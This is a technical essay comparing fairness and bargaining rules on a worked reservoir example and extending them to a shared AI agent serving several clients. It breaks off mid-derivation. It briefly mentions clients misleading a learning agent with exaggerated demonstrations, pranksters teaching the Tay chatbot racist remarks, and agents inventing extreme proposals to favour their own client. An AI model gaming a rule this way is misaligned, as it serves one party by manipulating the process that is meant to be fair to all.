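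The utilitarian sum adds the stakeholders' utilities and picks the plan with the highest total. Here it picks A, with 180 points, over B (165), D (160) and C (148). The rule treats all stakeholders equally, and no other plan could make one of them better off without making another worse off. However, Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that the sum ignores the fallback. A plan worth (100, 80, 5) would win with 185 points, even though it leaves the conservation body 5 points below what it gets with no agreement. The planner can prevent this by removing such plans before adding up the utilities.

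The dependence on scale is harder to remove. If the conservation body had rated the plans from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 100, plan D would have had the highest sum, just as it did when the planner counted the river's points three times.

The worst-off rule compares plans only by their lowest utility. The lowest utilities are 20 for A, 40 for B, 48 for C and 30 for D, so the rule picks C. It can be wasteful, because it ranks C equal to a plan worth (80, 80, 48), which would give the city and the farmers 30 more points each. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off stakeholders first, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on.

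Leximin can be applied to either utilities or gains over the fallback, and the two versions give different results here. The lowest gain is 30 under B and C, and 10 under A and D. Leximin on gains picks B over C because the second-lowest gain is 40 under B and 30 under C. Using utilities prioritizes whoever ends up worst off, while using gains prioritizes whoever profits least from the agreement, who may have been comfortable all along. Gains make sense if the planner considers each party entitled to its fallback. If the fallback only reflects who had more power beforehand, utilities seem closer to what "worst-off" ordinarily means.

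Both versions of leximin also depend on the rating scale. If the conservation body rates plans from 0 to 50, its gains from B and C shrink to 15 and 19, and leximin on gains switches to C. If it rates them from 0 to 300, leximin on utilities picks A, the plan that is worst for the river, because the higher ratings make the river seem better off.

A planner who finds the sum too harsh and leximin too extreme can use the generalised Gini function, which Siddique and colleagues recommend because it has all three of their properties. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by weights that get smaller along the way, and adds the results:

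*G*(*u*) = *w*₁*u*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*u*₍₂₎ + … + *w*ₙ*u*₍ₙ₎, with *w*₁ > *w*₂ > … > *w*ₙ > 0

Here *u*₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and *u*₍ₙ₎ the highest. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plan B scores 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 65 = 51. A and C score 49 each and D scores 45.5, so the rule selects B. The weights are assigned by rank, so they favour whichever stakeholder is worst off.

### Multiplying the gains

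The Nash bargaining solution is the plan with the largest Nash product, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)…(*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ), among those that leave nobody below the fallback. Plan B has the largest product, 45 × 40 × 30 = 54,000, compared with 35,000 for A, 34,200 for C and 22,750 for D.

The product of the stakeholders' gains depends on the percentage change in each gain. Moving from B to A raises the city's gain by 56% and the farmers' by 25% but cuts the river's by two-thirds, so the product falls. The stakeholder with the smallest gain therefore has some protection, though less than under leximin.

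The main argument for the product comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. He considered two parties and asked which rules satisfy four conditions. Three of them are efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives: if a rule picks a plan from a long list, it must pick the same plan from any shorter list that still contains it. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The proof is short:

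1. Take the agreement with the largest product of gains, and rescale both parties' utilities so that it gives each of them a gain of exactly 1. Scale invariance allows this.
2. No available agreement can now give the parties more than 2 in total. If one did, they could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise (1, 1), and the product of their expected gains would be above 1.
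3. Add imaginary agreements until the set is symmetric, still with no total above 2. In this larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice.
4. Take the imaginary agreements away again. Since (1, 1) is still available, the fourth condition requires the rule to pick it.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that strict individual rationality, which requires every party to gain something, can replace efficiency in this list without changing the result. A rule that meets the other three conditions and leaves everyone better off is therefore also efficient. Requiring only that nobody end up worse off is not enough, because a rule that always picks the fallback would meet that requirement and the other three conditions.

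If symmetry is dropped, the remaining conditions allow each party's gain to have its own exponent, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power. Under the product, B still ranks first when the river's exponent is twice the others'. Under the sum, doubling the river's points ties B and D at 205, which is one sign that the product is less sensitive to such adjustments here.

The second step of the proof relies on lotteries, but the reservoir table contains only four plans. If the authority could choose by lottery, a 69% chance of B, 21% of A and 10% of D would give the largest product of expected gains, about 54,800. That is only 1.5% above B's product, and an authority seems very unlikely to settle a region's water supply by lottery for so small an improvement.

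Nash's utilities describe how a party chooses between gambles. The city values the fallback at 20, B at 65 and A at 90, so it should be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 64% chance of A and a 36% chance of no agreement. The method of weights from the previous section doesn't involve gambles, so its numbers may not match the choices a party would make between them. The planner can check by asking the client to choose between B and the gamble. If the city much prefers B for certain, 65 is too low for use in a Nash product.

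Nash's rule gives less to parties who dislike risk. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a negotiation over a tariff between 0 and 1, in which the European Union wants a low tariff and a country seeking to join wants a high one. If both parties' utilities are linear in the tariff, the rule sets it at 0.5. If the country is more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 0.33. Both parties still rank the possible tariffs in the same order as before, but the country is more afraid of ending up with nothing. This may be a fair prediction of how real negotiations go, but it is a less attractive principle for dividing water, since small farmers probably have more to fear from a failed negotiation than a city does.

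### Kalai-Smorodinsky and the irrelevant alternatives

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the most disputed of Nash's conditions and arrived at a rule that compares each stakeholder's gain with the largest gain it could get from any plan that leaves nobody below the fallback. In the reservoir example, the largest gains are 70 for the city, 65 for the farmers and 38 for the river.

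| Plan | City's share of its largest gain | Farmers' share | River's share | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 77% | 26% | 26% |
| B | 64% | 62% | 79% | 62% |
| C | 43% | 46% | 100% | 43% |
| D | 14% | 100% | 92% | 14% |

The rule picks the plan whose smallest share is largest, which is B. Rescaling a stakeholder's utilities does not change the shares, so the rule can put the worst-off first and still be scale invariant. However, "worst-off" now means furthest from one's own best case, so a stakeholder whose best case is modest can have a high share and still be in real need.

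Kalai and Smorodinsky worked with two parties. With more than two, maximising only the smallest share can needlessly leave another party with less than it could have had. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule to any number of parties by treating the shares as leximin treats utilities. The result here is still B.

The dispute with Nash is about whether plans that nobody adopts should influence the outcome. Nash defended his condition by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair when they have many options should still be content with it when some of the other options disappear. Suppose somebody adds a plan E, worth (22, 22, 100), that sends nearly all the water down the river. Its Nash product is only 360, so Nash's rule still picks B. But E raises the river's largest possible gain from 38 to 90, so the share of that gain the river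 gets under B falls from 79% to 33%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore switches to C, which gives the conservation body 8 more points than B, even though neither rule picks E.

Kalai and Smorodinsky, by contrast, require that a party should not lose when new agreements appear that leave the other parties' best cases unchanged. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose plan F, worth (85, 80, 30), is added instead of E. Nobody's largest gain changes, but F has a Nash product of 78,000, so Nash's rule switches to it. The river's score drops from 40 points to 30, leaving the conservation body worse off even though the options have only improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule stays with B, because F gives the river only 53% of its largest gain.

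Both complaints are reasonable, and which one matters more depends on who writes the list. Language-model agents can easily produce new proposals. If they may add plans to the list, an agent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has reason to invent extreme ones that favour its client, so Nash's rule seems safer. If the authority fixes the list and expects engineering improvements to extend it, the stakeholders will probably more readily accept a rule that doesn't leave one of them worse off when the options improve.

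The planner should commit to its preferred rule before anyone knows the numbers. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two sets of conditions lead to different results, each side will argue for the set that favours it. He faced a similar conflict when negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to share savings of $5 million.

The table sets the rules so far against the announcements.

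| Rule | Nobody below the fallback | Wastes nothing | Equal standing | Worst-off first | Scale invariance | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | A |
| Leximin on utilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| Leximin on gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, judged by gains | No | B |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | B |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, as extended by Imai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, judged by shares | Yes | B |

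Three of the five rules pick B with these numbers, but might not with others. All three also start from the fallback, so a different fallback could lead them to pick different options or all switch to the same new one.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

On this table the sum looks like the weakest candidate, but it has a strong argument behind it. John Harsanyi published it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

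1. Each stakeholder ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The planner also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some score.
3. If every stakeholder considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if in addition one of them considers it better, the planner ranks it higher.

The planner's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities plus a constant, or *u* = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b* in the notation of Mongin (1994).

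In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive this without advanced mathematics, using two people who receive fruit. The same steps work for the city and the farmers. Each party's worst outcome has a utility of 0 for that party, and the authority's score is 0 when both get their worst. The next step is to compare two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives both parties a good outcome and tails gives both their worst. In the split toss, heads gives the city its good outcome and the farmers their worst, and tails does the reverse.

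Each party has an even chance of its good outcome in either toss, so neither party prefers one toss to the other, and by the third premise the authority must rate the tosses equally. The authority's score for a toss is the average of its two results. The score for both parties doing well must therefore equal the score for only the city doing well plus the score for only the farmers doing well. When the farmers' outcome is fixed, the authority must rank lotteries as the city does, so its score is the city's utility times some constant. The same holds for the farmers, so the authority's total score is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

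A planner who uses another rule can choose an option that every stakeholder likes less than an available alternative. Suppose two stakeholders can either take 10 points each for certain or toss a coin for 100, with nothing for the loser. Both prefer the toss, which gives each of them 50 points on average. A planner who applies the worst-off rule to the final results chooses the 10 points, because the toss always leaves one stakeholder with 0.

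That planner could answer that the aim was to protect the loser, and most objections to the premises take this form. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject the third premise, because they would prefer the joint toss, which always leaves the parties equal, to the split one. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. When two people cannot share something and it would be equally good for either to have it, expected utility gives the planner no reason to toss a coin, although most people would consider the toss fairer than handing it to one of them.

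A planner who accepts all three premises still does not know which plan to choose, because the theorem does not specify the weights. Suppose the city and the farmers each have a weight of 1 and the river has a weight of *w*. The weighted sum ranks A first when *w* is below 1.75, B between 1.75 and 2, D between 2 and 5, and C above 5, so the theorem does not exclude any of the four plans.

Equal weights don't solve the problem, because they are meaningful only when the utility scales are comparable. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the planner can always rescale the utilities so that every weight becomes 1, which moves the decision from the weights to the scales. The planner could instead score the fallback as 0 and each stakeholder's favourite plan as 1, so that the sum doesn't depend on the stakeholders' original scales. D then has the highest total, at 2.06 against 2.05 for B and 2.03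 for A, even though it gives the city only a seventh of its possible gain. Although this method looks neutral, it treats the city's whole range of 70 points and the river's 38 as equally important, which someone would have to defend. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue more generally in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that the planner chooses the weights, and that uniform weights are also a value judgement.

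The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities measure how people choose between gambles, while utilitarians want to add up well-being, and nobody has shown that the two are the same quantity. Greaves considers this a dispute about words. She argues that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and conclude that the theorem then yields a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum. Under either defence, the water authority must still decide how many of the city's points are worth one of the river's.

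### One formula with a dial

A planner who cannot settle on a rule can at least put several of them on one scale. The generalised *p*-mean of *N* positive utilities is

*M*ₚ(*u*) = [(*u*₁ᵖ + *u*₂ᵖ + … + *u*ₙᵖ)/*N*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks plans in the same order as the sum. As *p* falls, low utilities count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, replaces it there. At minus infinity only the lowest utility counts.

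| *p* | A | B | C | D | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 53.3 | A |
| 0 | 50.1 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | B |
| −1 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 44.6 | B |
| −4 | 26.3 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 37.6 | C |
| Minus infinity | 20.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 30.0 | C |

As *p* falls, the choice changes from A to B near *p* = 0.4 and from B to C between *p* = −3 and *p* = −4. D never ranks first. A planner doesn't need an exact value of *p*, since any value from −3 to 0.3 gives B.

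Nash welfare at *p* = 0 multiplies utilities, whereas the Nash bargaining solution multiplies gains. Both pick B here, but they can pick different plans. If the conservation body adds 100 points to all its ratings, its gains stay the same, so the Nash bargaining solution still picks B. Nash welfare switches to A because the river now appears well off under every plan. The planner must therefore decide what a utility of zero means before choosing *p*.

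According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), the *p*-means are the only welfare functions that satisfy several standard conditions, including symmetry and independence of scale. This independence of scale is weaker than Nash's because it covers only multiplying everybody's utilities by the same number, not one stakeholder changing its scale alone.

### A shortlist that covers every *p*

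In the reservoir example anyone can calculate all the *p*-means by hand. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions follows a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, and there are far too many possible policies to list. Small changes in *p* can also lead to very different policies. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a short list, or portfolio, that contains a nearly optimal policy for every *p* from minus infinity to 1. Their method works as follows:

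1. Choose a tolerance α, for example 0.9. A policy is then good enough for a given *p* if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible score for that *p*.
2. Start at *p*₀ = −ln *N*/ln(1/α) and find the best policy there. At this value the *p*-mean is already so close to the lowest utility that the same policy is good enough for every smaller *p*.
3. Search upwards for a value of *p* up to which the policy is certain to remain good enough.
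4. Find the best policy at that value, add it to the list and search upwards again, until *p* reaches 1.

The third step is a line search between two values, *a* and *b*, which start at the current *p* and 1. A *p*-mean never falls when *p* rises, so if the policy's score at *a* is at least α times the best possible score at *b*, the policy is good enough everywhere in between, and the search ends at *b*. Otherwise, the algorithm tests the midpoint. If the policy's score at *a* is at least √α times the best possible score at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new *a*; otherwise, it becomes the new *b*. Using √α instead of α makes the test stricter, and Kim and colleagues show that this makes the search finish sooner.

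With three stakeholders and a tolerance of 0.9, the reservoir search starts at *p* = −10.4, where C is best. The successive midpoints are −4.7, −1.9 and −0.43, where the search stops. B is the best plan there and remains good enough up to *p* = 1, where its average of 55 is 92% of A's 60. The shortlist is therefore C and B.

The list omits Plan A, which has the highest simple sum. The authority may accept losing 8% of the total in exchange for a simpler decision, but the city would lose 25 of its 90 points and might reasonably ask why its favourite plan was left out. A policy can be nearly optimal for the group but far from optimal for one member, so the planner should show the stakeholders what each listed policy would give them individually and tell them which tolerance produced the list.

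The list stays short even with many stakeholders. Its length grows at most in proportion to ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The number of stakeholders does not appear in this bound and only very weakly affects how many optimisation problems the algorithm must solve. Tightening the tolerance α from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the bound.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers weekly automated voice messages about health. Health workers can also phone a limited number of women each week to keep them engaged, and a policy determines whom they call. Different reward functions prioritize different groups, for example by age or education. The researchers scored each portfolio at the value of *p* where it performed worst, so a score of 0.98 means that for every *p*, the best policy in the portfolio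 achieved at least 98% of the optimum.

| Policies in the portfolio | Kim and colleagues' method | Best policies for random values of *p* | Random policies | Problems solved by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.635 | 30 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 69 |

Two policies were almost enough to cover every attitude from purely adding up the stakeholders' interests to protecting only the worst-off. But optimising for two random values of *p* already scored 0.941, so the careful search added little. It helped much more in a simulated taxi service with four routes, where three policies from the search scored 0.97 and three from random values of *p* scored only 0.65. The search's score in the taxi simulation fell to 0.87 with eight policies, then rose to 0.99 with ten. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop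 to randomness in the training and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

They also propose a version that needs less computation, for planners with a fixed computing budget. It solves the problem at *p*₀ and at *p* = 1, estimates which interval between solved values has the worst coverage, and next solves the problem at that interval's midpoint. On the health data, it reached 0.990 with seven policies after solving seven problems, while the full method solved 69.

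The experiment used existing data, and both methods chose from a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained. It shows that a few policies can represent a wide range of values. Only a trial with health workers could show whether such a list helps them make better decisions or agree more easily.

### Learning the rule from people's choices

The planner could also infer a rule from what people choose, rather than picking one by its properties. The best-known early attempt is *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind. Groups of people with unequal starting money played a game in which they could pay into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back. The researchers trained simulated players to behave like the human ones, then trained an AI system to design a rule that the simulated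 players would vote for. The resulting rule reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed little. When real people voted, a majority preferred it to standard alternatives, such as dividing the fund equally or returning money in proportion to contributions.

The planner in that study didn't need a theory of fairness, but it needed voters who had little at stake and could vote again after living under each rule. Votes would be less helpful to the water authority because majority preferences among plans A, C and D form a cycle. The city and the farmers prefer A to C, the city and the river prefer C to D, and the farmers and the river prefer D to A. Voting on rules instead of plans would not necessarily help, since three parties who know the numbers can see which plan each rule leads to.

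In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained an AI planner to maximise the players' total return. It learned to be generous when resources were plentiful and to give temporarily less to players who kept everything for themselves. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain, which the players preferred. This is encouraging for planners who need the parties' consent, because a learned rule can serve as a draft for one that people can read and dispute.

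Another approach is to learn the rule from the planner's past decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Kanad Pardeshi and colleagues assume that a policymaker's decisions follow some *p*-mean, possibly with different weights for different people. They prove that a moderate number of past decisions is enough to recover it, even when some of them are noisy. If the water authority had preferred B to A and B to C on earlier occasions, and gave all three parties equal weight, its *p* would have to lie between about −3.7 and 0.4.

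A rule recovered this way can show that a planner acted on different values from the ones it announced. Using the rule to make new decisions is riskier. If the authority favoured the city for years because the city had better lawyers, the learned weights will favour the city too, and the agents will apply them far more consistently than the authority did.

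## One agent serving several clients over many decisions

The rules above are for choosing a single plan. A shared agent running the reservoir would instead decide every week, for years, how much water to release and to whom. The planner has to specify whether the welfare function applies to each year or to the average of many years. The clients may also expect different weather, and they will know that the agent infers their preferences from their behavior.

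### Fair every year, or fair on average

Suppose the agent can follow one of two policies for the city and the farmers. This example omits the river to keep the sums short. Under policy X, the agent tosses a coin each year between the city and the farmers, giving the winner 9 points and the loser 1. Under policy Y, it gives each 4 points every year. The authority compares the policies by Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the utilities.

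In any single year, X scores √(9 × 1) = 3 and Y scores √(4 × 4) = 4, so Y is better. But X gives each party an average of 5 points a year. If the authority averages each party's points before applying the formula, X scores √(5 × 5) = 5 and beats Y, which still scores 4.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, have names for the two calculations:

- expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[*W*(*G*)]
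- scalarised expected returns (SER): *W*(E[*G*])

Here *G* lists what each client receives in total during one run, such as a year, *W* is the welfare function, and E is the average over all possible runs. If *W* is a plain sum, the order of *W* and E makes no difference, and X beats Y 10 to 8 either way. With Nash welfare, ESR is never higher than SER. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose ESR because SER can rate a policy as fair when it is unfair in every run.

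*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where each criterion fits. ESR fits medical treatment, because a patient goes through a treatment once, and a good average over many patients is little help if this one goes badly. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average speed and power use, so SER fits. The shortlist method of Kim and colleagues works with either.

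The reservoir falls in between, because the parties will live through many years but may not survive a run of bad ones. The next table shows the geometric mean of the parties' total points over several years, divided by the number of years.

| Years counted together | X, average score per year | Y, score per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

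X is better if the parties can wait three years for their luck to even out. If a single year with only one point would bankrupt the farmers, the authority should judge each year separately.

Mertens and colleagues trained agents under each criterion, ESR and SER, to schedule three workers of differing skill who share three jobs involving toxic substances. Each worker's score falls along an S-shaped curve as their exposure for the month passes 400. The ESR agent rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400. The SER agent protected two workers and left the least experienced one with the most exposure.

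The S-shaped curve probably explains more of this result than the use of SER does. Once a worker's dose is far above 400, further exposure hardly lowers that worker's score. Under the experiment's formulas, keeping everyone at 400 scores 1.5 out of 3, while giving the least experienced worker the worst job every day scores about 1.9 on either criterion. The ESR agent therefore seems not to have found the schedule that scores best under ESR. A planner can't rely on ESR to protect a client when the welfare function gives a higher score for sacrificing one.

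### What each client has already received

An agent that remembers which party had the last good year can do better than both X and Y. It has the parties take turns instead of using X's coin flip, so each is guaranteed 10 points every two years.

An agent that maximises Nash welfare also needs to track what each client has received within a year. Suppose that by July the city has received 6 points and the farmers 2, and the next release can add either 3 for the city and 1 for the farmers, or 1 and 3. The first option brings Nash welfare to √(9 × 3) = 5.2 and the second to √(7 × 5) = 5.9, so the farmers should get the larger share. If the farmers had received 6 points and the city 2, the city should get the larger share. The reservoir may hold the same amount of water in both cases, so the water level alone is not enough to determine the right release. An agent that maximises the sum does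 not need the earlier totals, since both releases add 4 points.

The remedy is to give the agent the running totals as well as the water level. Siddique and colleagues show that policies with this information can be fairer than policies without it. However, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Dividing indivisible items among several people is already that hard, and an agent faces the same problem when the items arrive one at a time. Efficient methods exist for the SER version, but a planner who insists on fairness within each run has to accept an approximate solution.

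The planner must also decide when to check the totals. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, people in B fall ill while they wait. A monthly check would catch this difference, which a check only at the end would miss. The paper also allows for checks at every step, or after particular events, such as each millionth dose. For the farmers, a sensible time to check is before the growing season ends, because water in November cannot make up for a shortage in July.

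How far back should the agent's memory go? Suppose one client uses a service alone for ten rounds before another joins. An agent that remembers everything may then favour the newcomer until their totals match, which penalises the first client for rounds in which nobody else wanted anything. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

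*Z*ₜ = γ*Z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ is what a client receives in round *t*, and *Z*ₜ is the total the agent uses to judge fairness. Past benefits have no weight if γ = 0 and keep their full weight if γ = 1. For values in between, a past benefit loses half its weight every ln(½)/ln γ rounds. If the water authority updates the totals monthly and sets γ to 0.9, the weight halves about every six and a half months, and water received two years ago keeps 8% of its weight.

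Kumar and Yeoh tested this with an agent that gave two items per round to ten clients, two of whom nearly always had more use for them than the others did. With full memory, the agent learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 rounds, but in runs of 10,000 it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with a fading memory still learned to share fairly in the longer runs. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the difference to the ever-growing totals under full memory, which make learning harder, whereas a fading total can never exceed the largest possible benefit divided by 1 − γ. They tested only one learning algorithm, and rescaling the totals might have allowed the agent with full memory to learn in the longer runs too.

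However, ease of learning is a poor reason to forget a real injustice. If the city takes too much water for ten years and then stops, a memory with γ = 0.9 erases most of the farmers' claim within two years. A city that knows this has a reason to delay any settlement.

### Clients who expect different weather

Everyone knows the odds of policy X's coin, but the parties can disagree about the odds of a dry year. Suppose the city puts the probability of a dry year at 0.8 and the farmers put it at 0.2. Some spare water is available after the season. Each party values all of it at 30 points, half of it at 20 and none of it at 0.

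The agent could split the water and give each party 20 points, but both would rather bet, with the city getting all the water after a dry year and the farmers getting it all after a wet one. Each believes it has an 80% chance of getting 30 points, or an expected 24 points.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that a shared agent has to settle bets like this if its policy is to be Pareto-efficient by the clients' own estimates. The argument has three steps:

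1. If the clients can agree on lotteries between policies, any Pareto-efficient policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂] for some fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Each client's expected utility uses that client's own beliefs.
2. A client's expected utility is a sum over everything the agent might observe. Each term multiplies the probability the client gave that observation by the utility the client expects after it.
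3. Once the agent has observed something, it can affect only the terms for that observation. From then on, each client's weight is therefore its original weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened.

If the weights start equal, then after a dry year the city's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the farmers' is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2. Giving the city all the water now scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to the farmers scores 6. An agent whose weights stayed at 0.5 would always split the water, which both parties like less before they know whether the year will be dry. If the clients share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

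After a dry year, the farmers receive nothing under the agreement, and they may refuse to honour it even though they knew the terms. If they can leave after losing, the city has no reason to trust the bet. Critch's theorem allows weights that give a client less than it could get by itself, and he lists these fallbacks among the problems his result leaves open. The authority could make the agreement binding or guarantee each party a minimum. If the only choices are all, half or nothing, any minimum above zero forces an even split, and each party expects 4 points less than it would from the bet.

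The shift can also become extreme. If neither party revises its forecast and six of the next ten years are dry, the city's weight rises to 0.94, even though its forecast of eight dry years was also wrong. The shift would be smaller if the parties learned from the weather, because their forecasts would move closer together.

The best argument that it is fair to reward forecasting like this is that both sides want the bet, and it may persuade them to share an agent in the first place. Critch worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which presented his result as a possible way to make a shared system more attractive to rival AI developers than a race. The argument against is that the city can afford better hydrologists, and the farmers still need as much water when their forecasts are wrong.

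The bet also yields less than the parties expect. Their expectations add up to 48 points, but only one of them can win, so they always receive 30 in total. Splitting the water would give them 40. Philippe Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) questions agreements of this kind, in which people support the same choice only because they disagree about both the facts and the goals. A public authority would probably do better to commission one forecast and use it for everybody. Bets seem more suitable for companies that can afford to lose them.

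### Clients who know they are being compared

A shared agent also has to learn what its clients want. Researchers often model learning from one person as an assistance game, in which a human knows the goal, a machine does not, and both succeed only if the machine achieves it. The human therefore has an incentive to teach the machine well.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people, or principals. Each principal has private preferences and acts for a while. The agent then infers those preferences from the principals' actions and tries to maximise their total utility. Because the principals no longer share a goal, each may gain by acting as if they had different preferences.

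Suppose the agent copies the average of what its clients demonstrate. The city wants 70% of the summer releases, and the farmers' behaviour suggests that the city should get 40%. If the city behaves as if it needed 100%, the average is exactly the 70% it wants. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that this kind of exaggeration works against a common family of learning methods and that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration. They also apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard, which implies that no method can fully prevent the problem unless the planner restricts the outcomes or who decides.

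A client has less reason to lie if it has to live with the results of its own demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues use a weight β for how much the client cares about those direct results, compared with what the agent does afterwards. They illustrate the effect with three clients who vote on three plans, with ties broken at random. One client might value the plans at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the other two vote for its second and third choices. If it votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to it on average. If it votes for its second choice, it gets 0.4, a gain of about 0.07. But if it must also live under the plan it votes for, and β is 1, the dishonest vote loses it 0.1, which is more than it gains.

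Of all possible sets of values that sum to 1, the share that could let a client gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth. A high enough β makes honesty the best choice for every client, but only if each client's favourite plan beats its next best by some minimum margin. A client that values its top two plans almost equally may still gain by lying. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had bad consequences for the users.

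The authority could treat past water use as a demonstration, since water costs money. But if one summer's use determines the next ten years' allocation, β is only about 0.1, and the city may find it worthwhile to run its sprinklers more than it needs to in order to get a larger allocation. Meter readings taken before anyone knew they would be used to set allocations would be safer.

Even honest demonstrations can reveal too little. If two clients value three plans at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), each demonstrates its own favourite, and the agent never learns that the middle plan, like Plan B in the reservoir example, is a compromise with the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the agent carry out a client's choice only the first time the client makes it. Clients who prefer their rewards early then work through the options from best to worst, which reveals their full rankings.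 With *M* options, the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total grows no faster than √(*M* log *M*) in the worst case. This guarantee is loose. For a reservoir, the clients would also have to live under each plan in turn, including the bad ones.

Fickinger and colleagues ran their experiments in small grid worlds. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games up to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, its game has one human and one assistant, so it does not test what happens when clients compete for the assistant's help.

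## Choosing the procedure by which agents settle a conflict

When only one agent may make an offer, that agent's client gets their favourite plan. A planner can reduce this advantage by letting the other side make a counteroffer.

### Alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two parties who divide something worth 1:

1. Party 1 proposes a split.
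2. Party 2 accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses.
3. After a refusal, one period passes and party 2 proposes a split.
4. They keep taking turns until somebody accepts.

Both parties lose by waiting. A share received one period later is worth *d*₁ times as much to party 1 as the same share now, and *d*₂ times as much to party 2, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ measure the parties' patience and lie between 0 and 1.

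Suppose party 1 asks for *x* whenever it proposes, and party 2 asks for *y*. By refusing, party 2 can get *y* one period later, which is worth *d*₂*y* today. Party 1 must leave it that much and has no reason to leave more, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − *x* = *d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂*x*, and therefore

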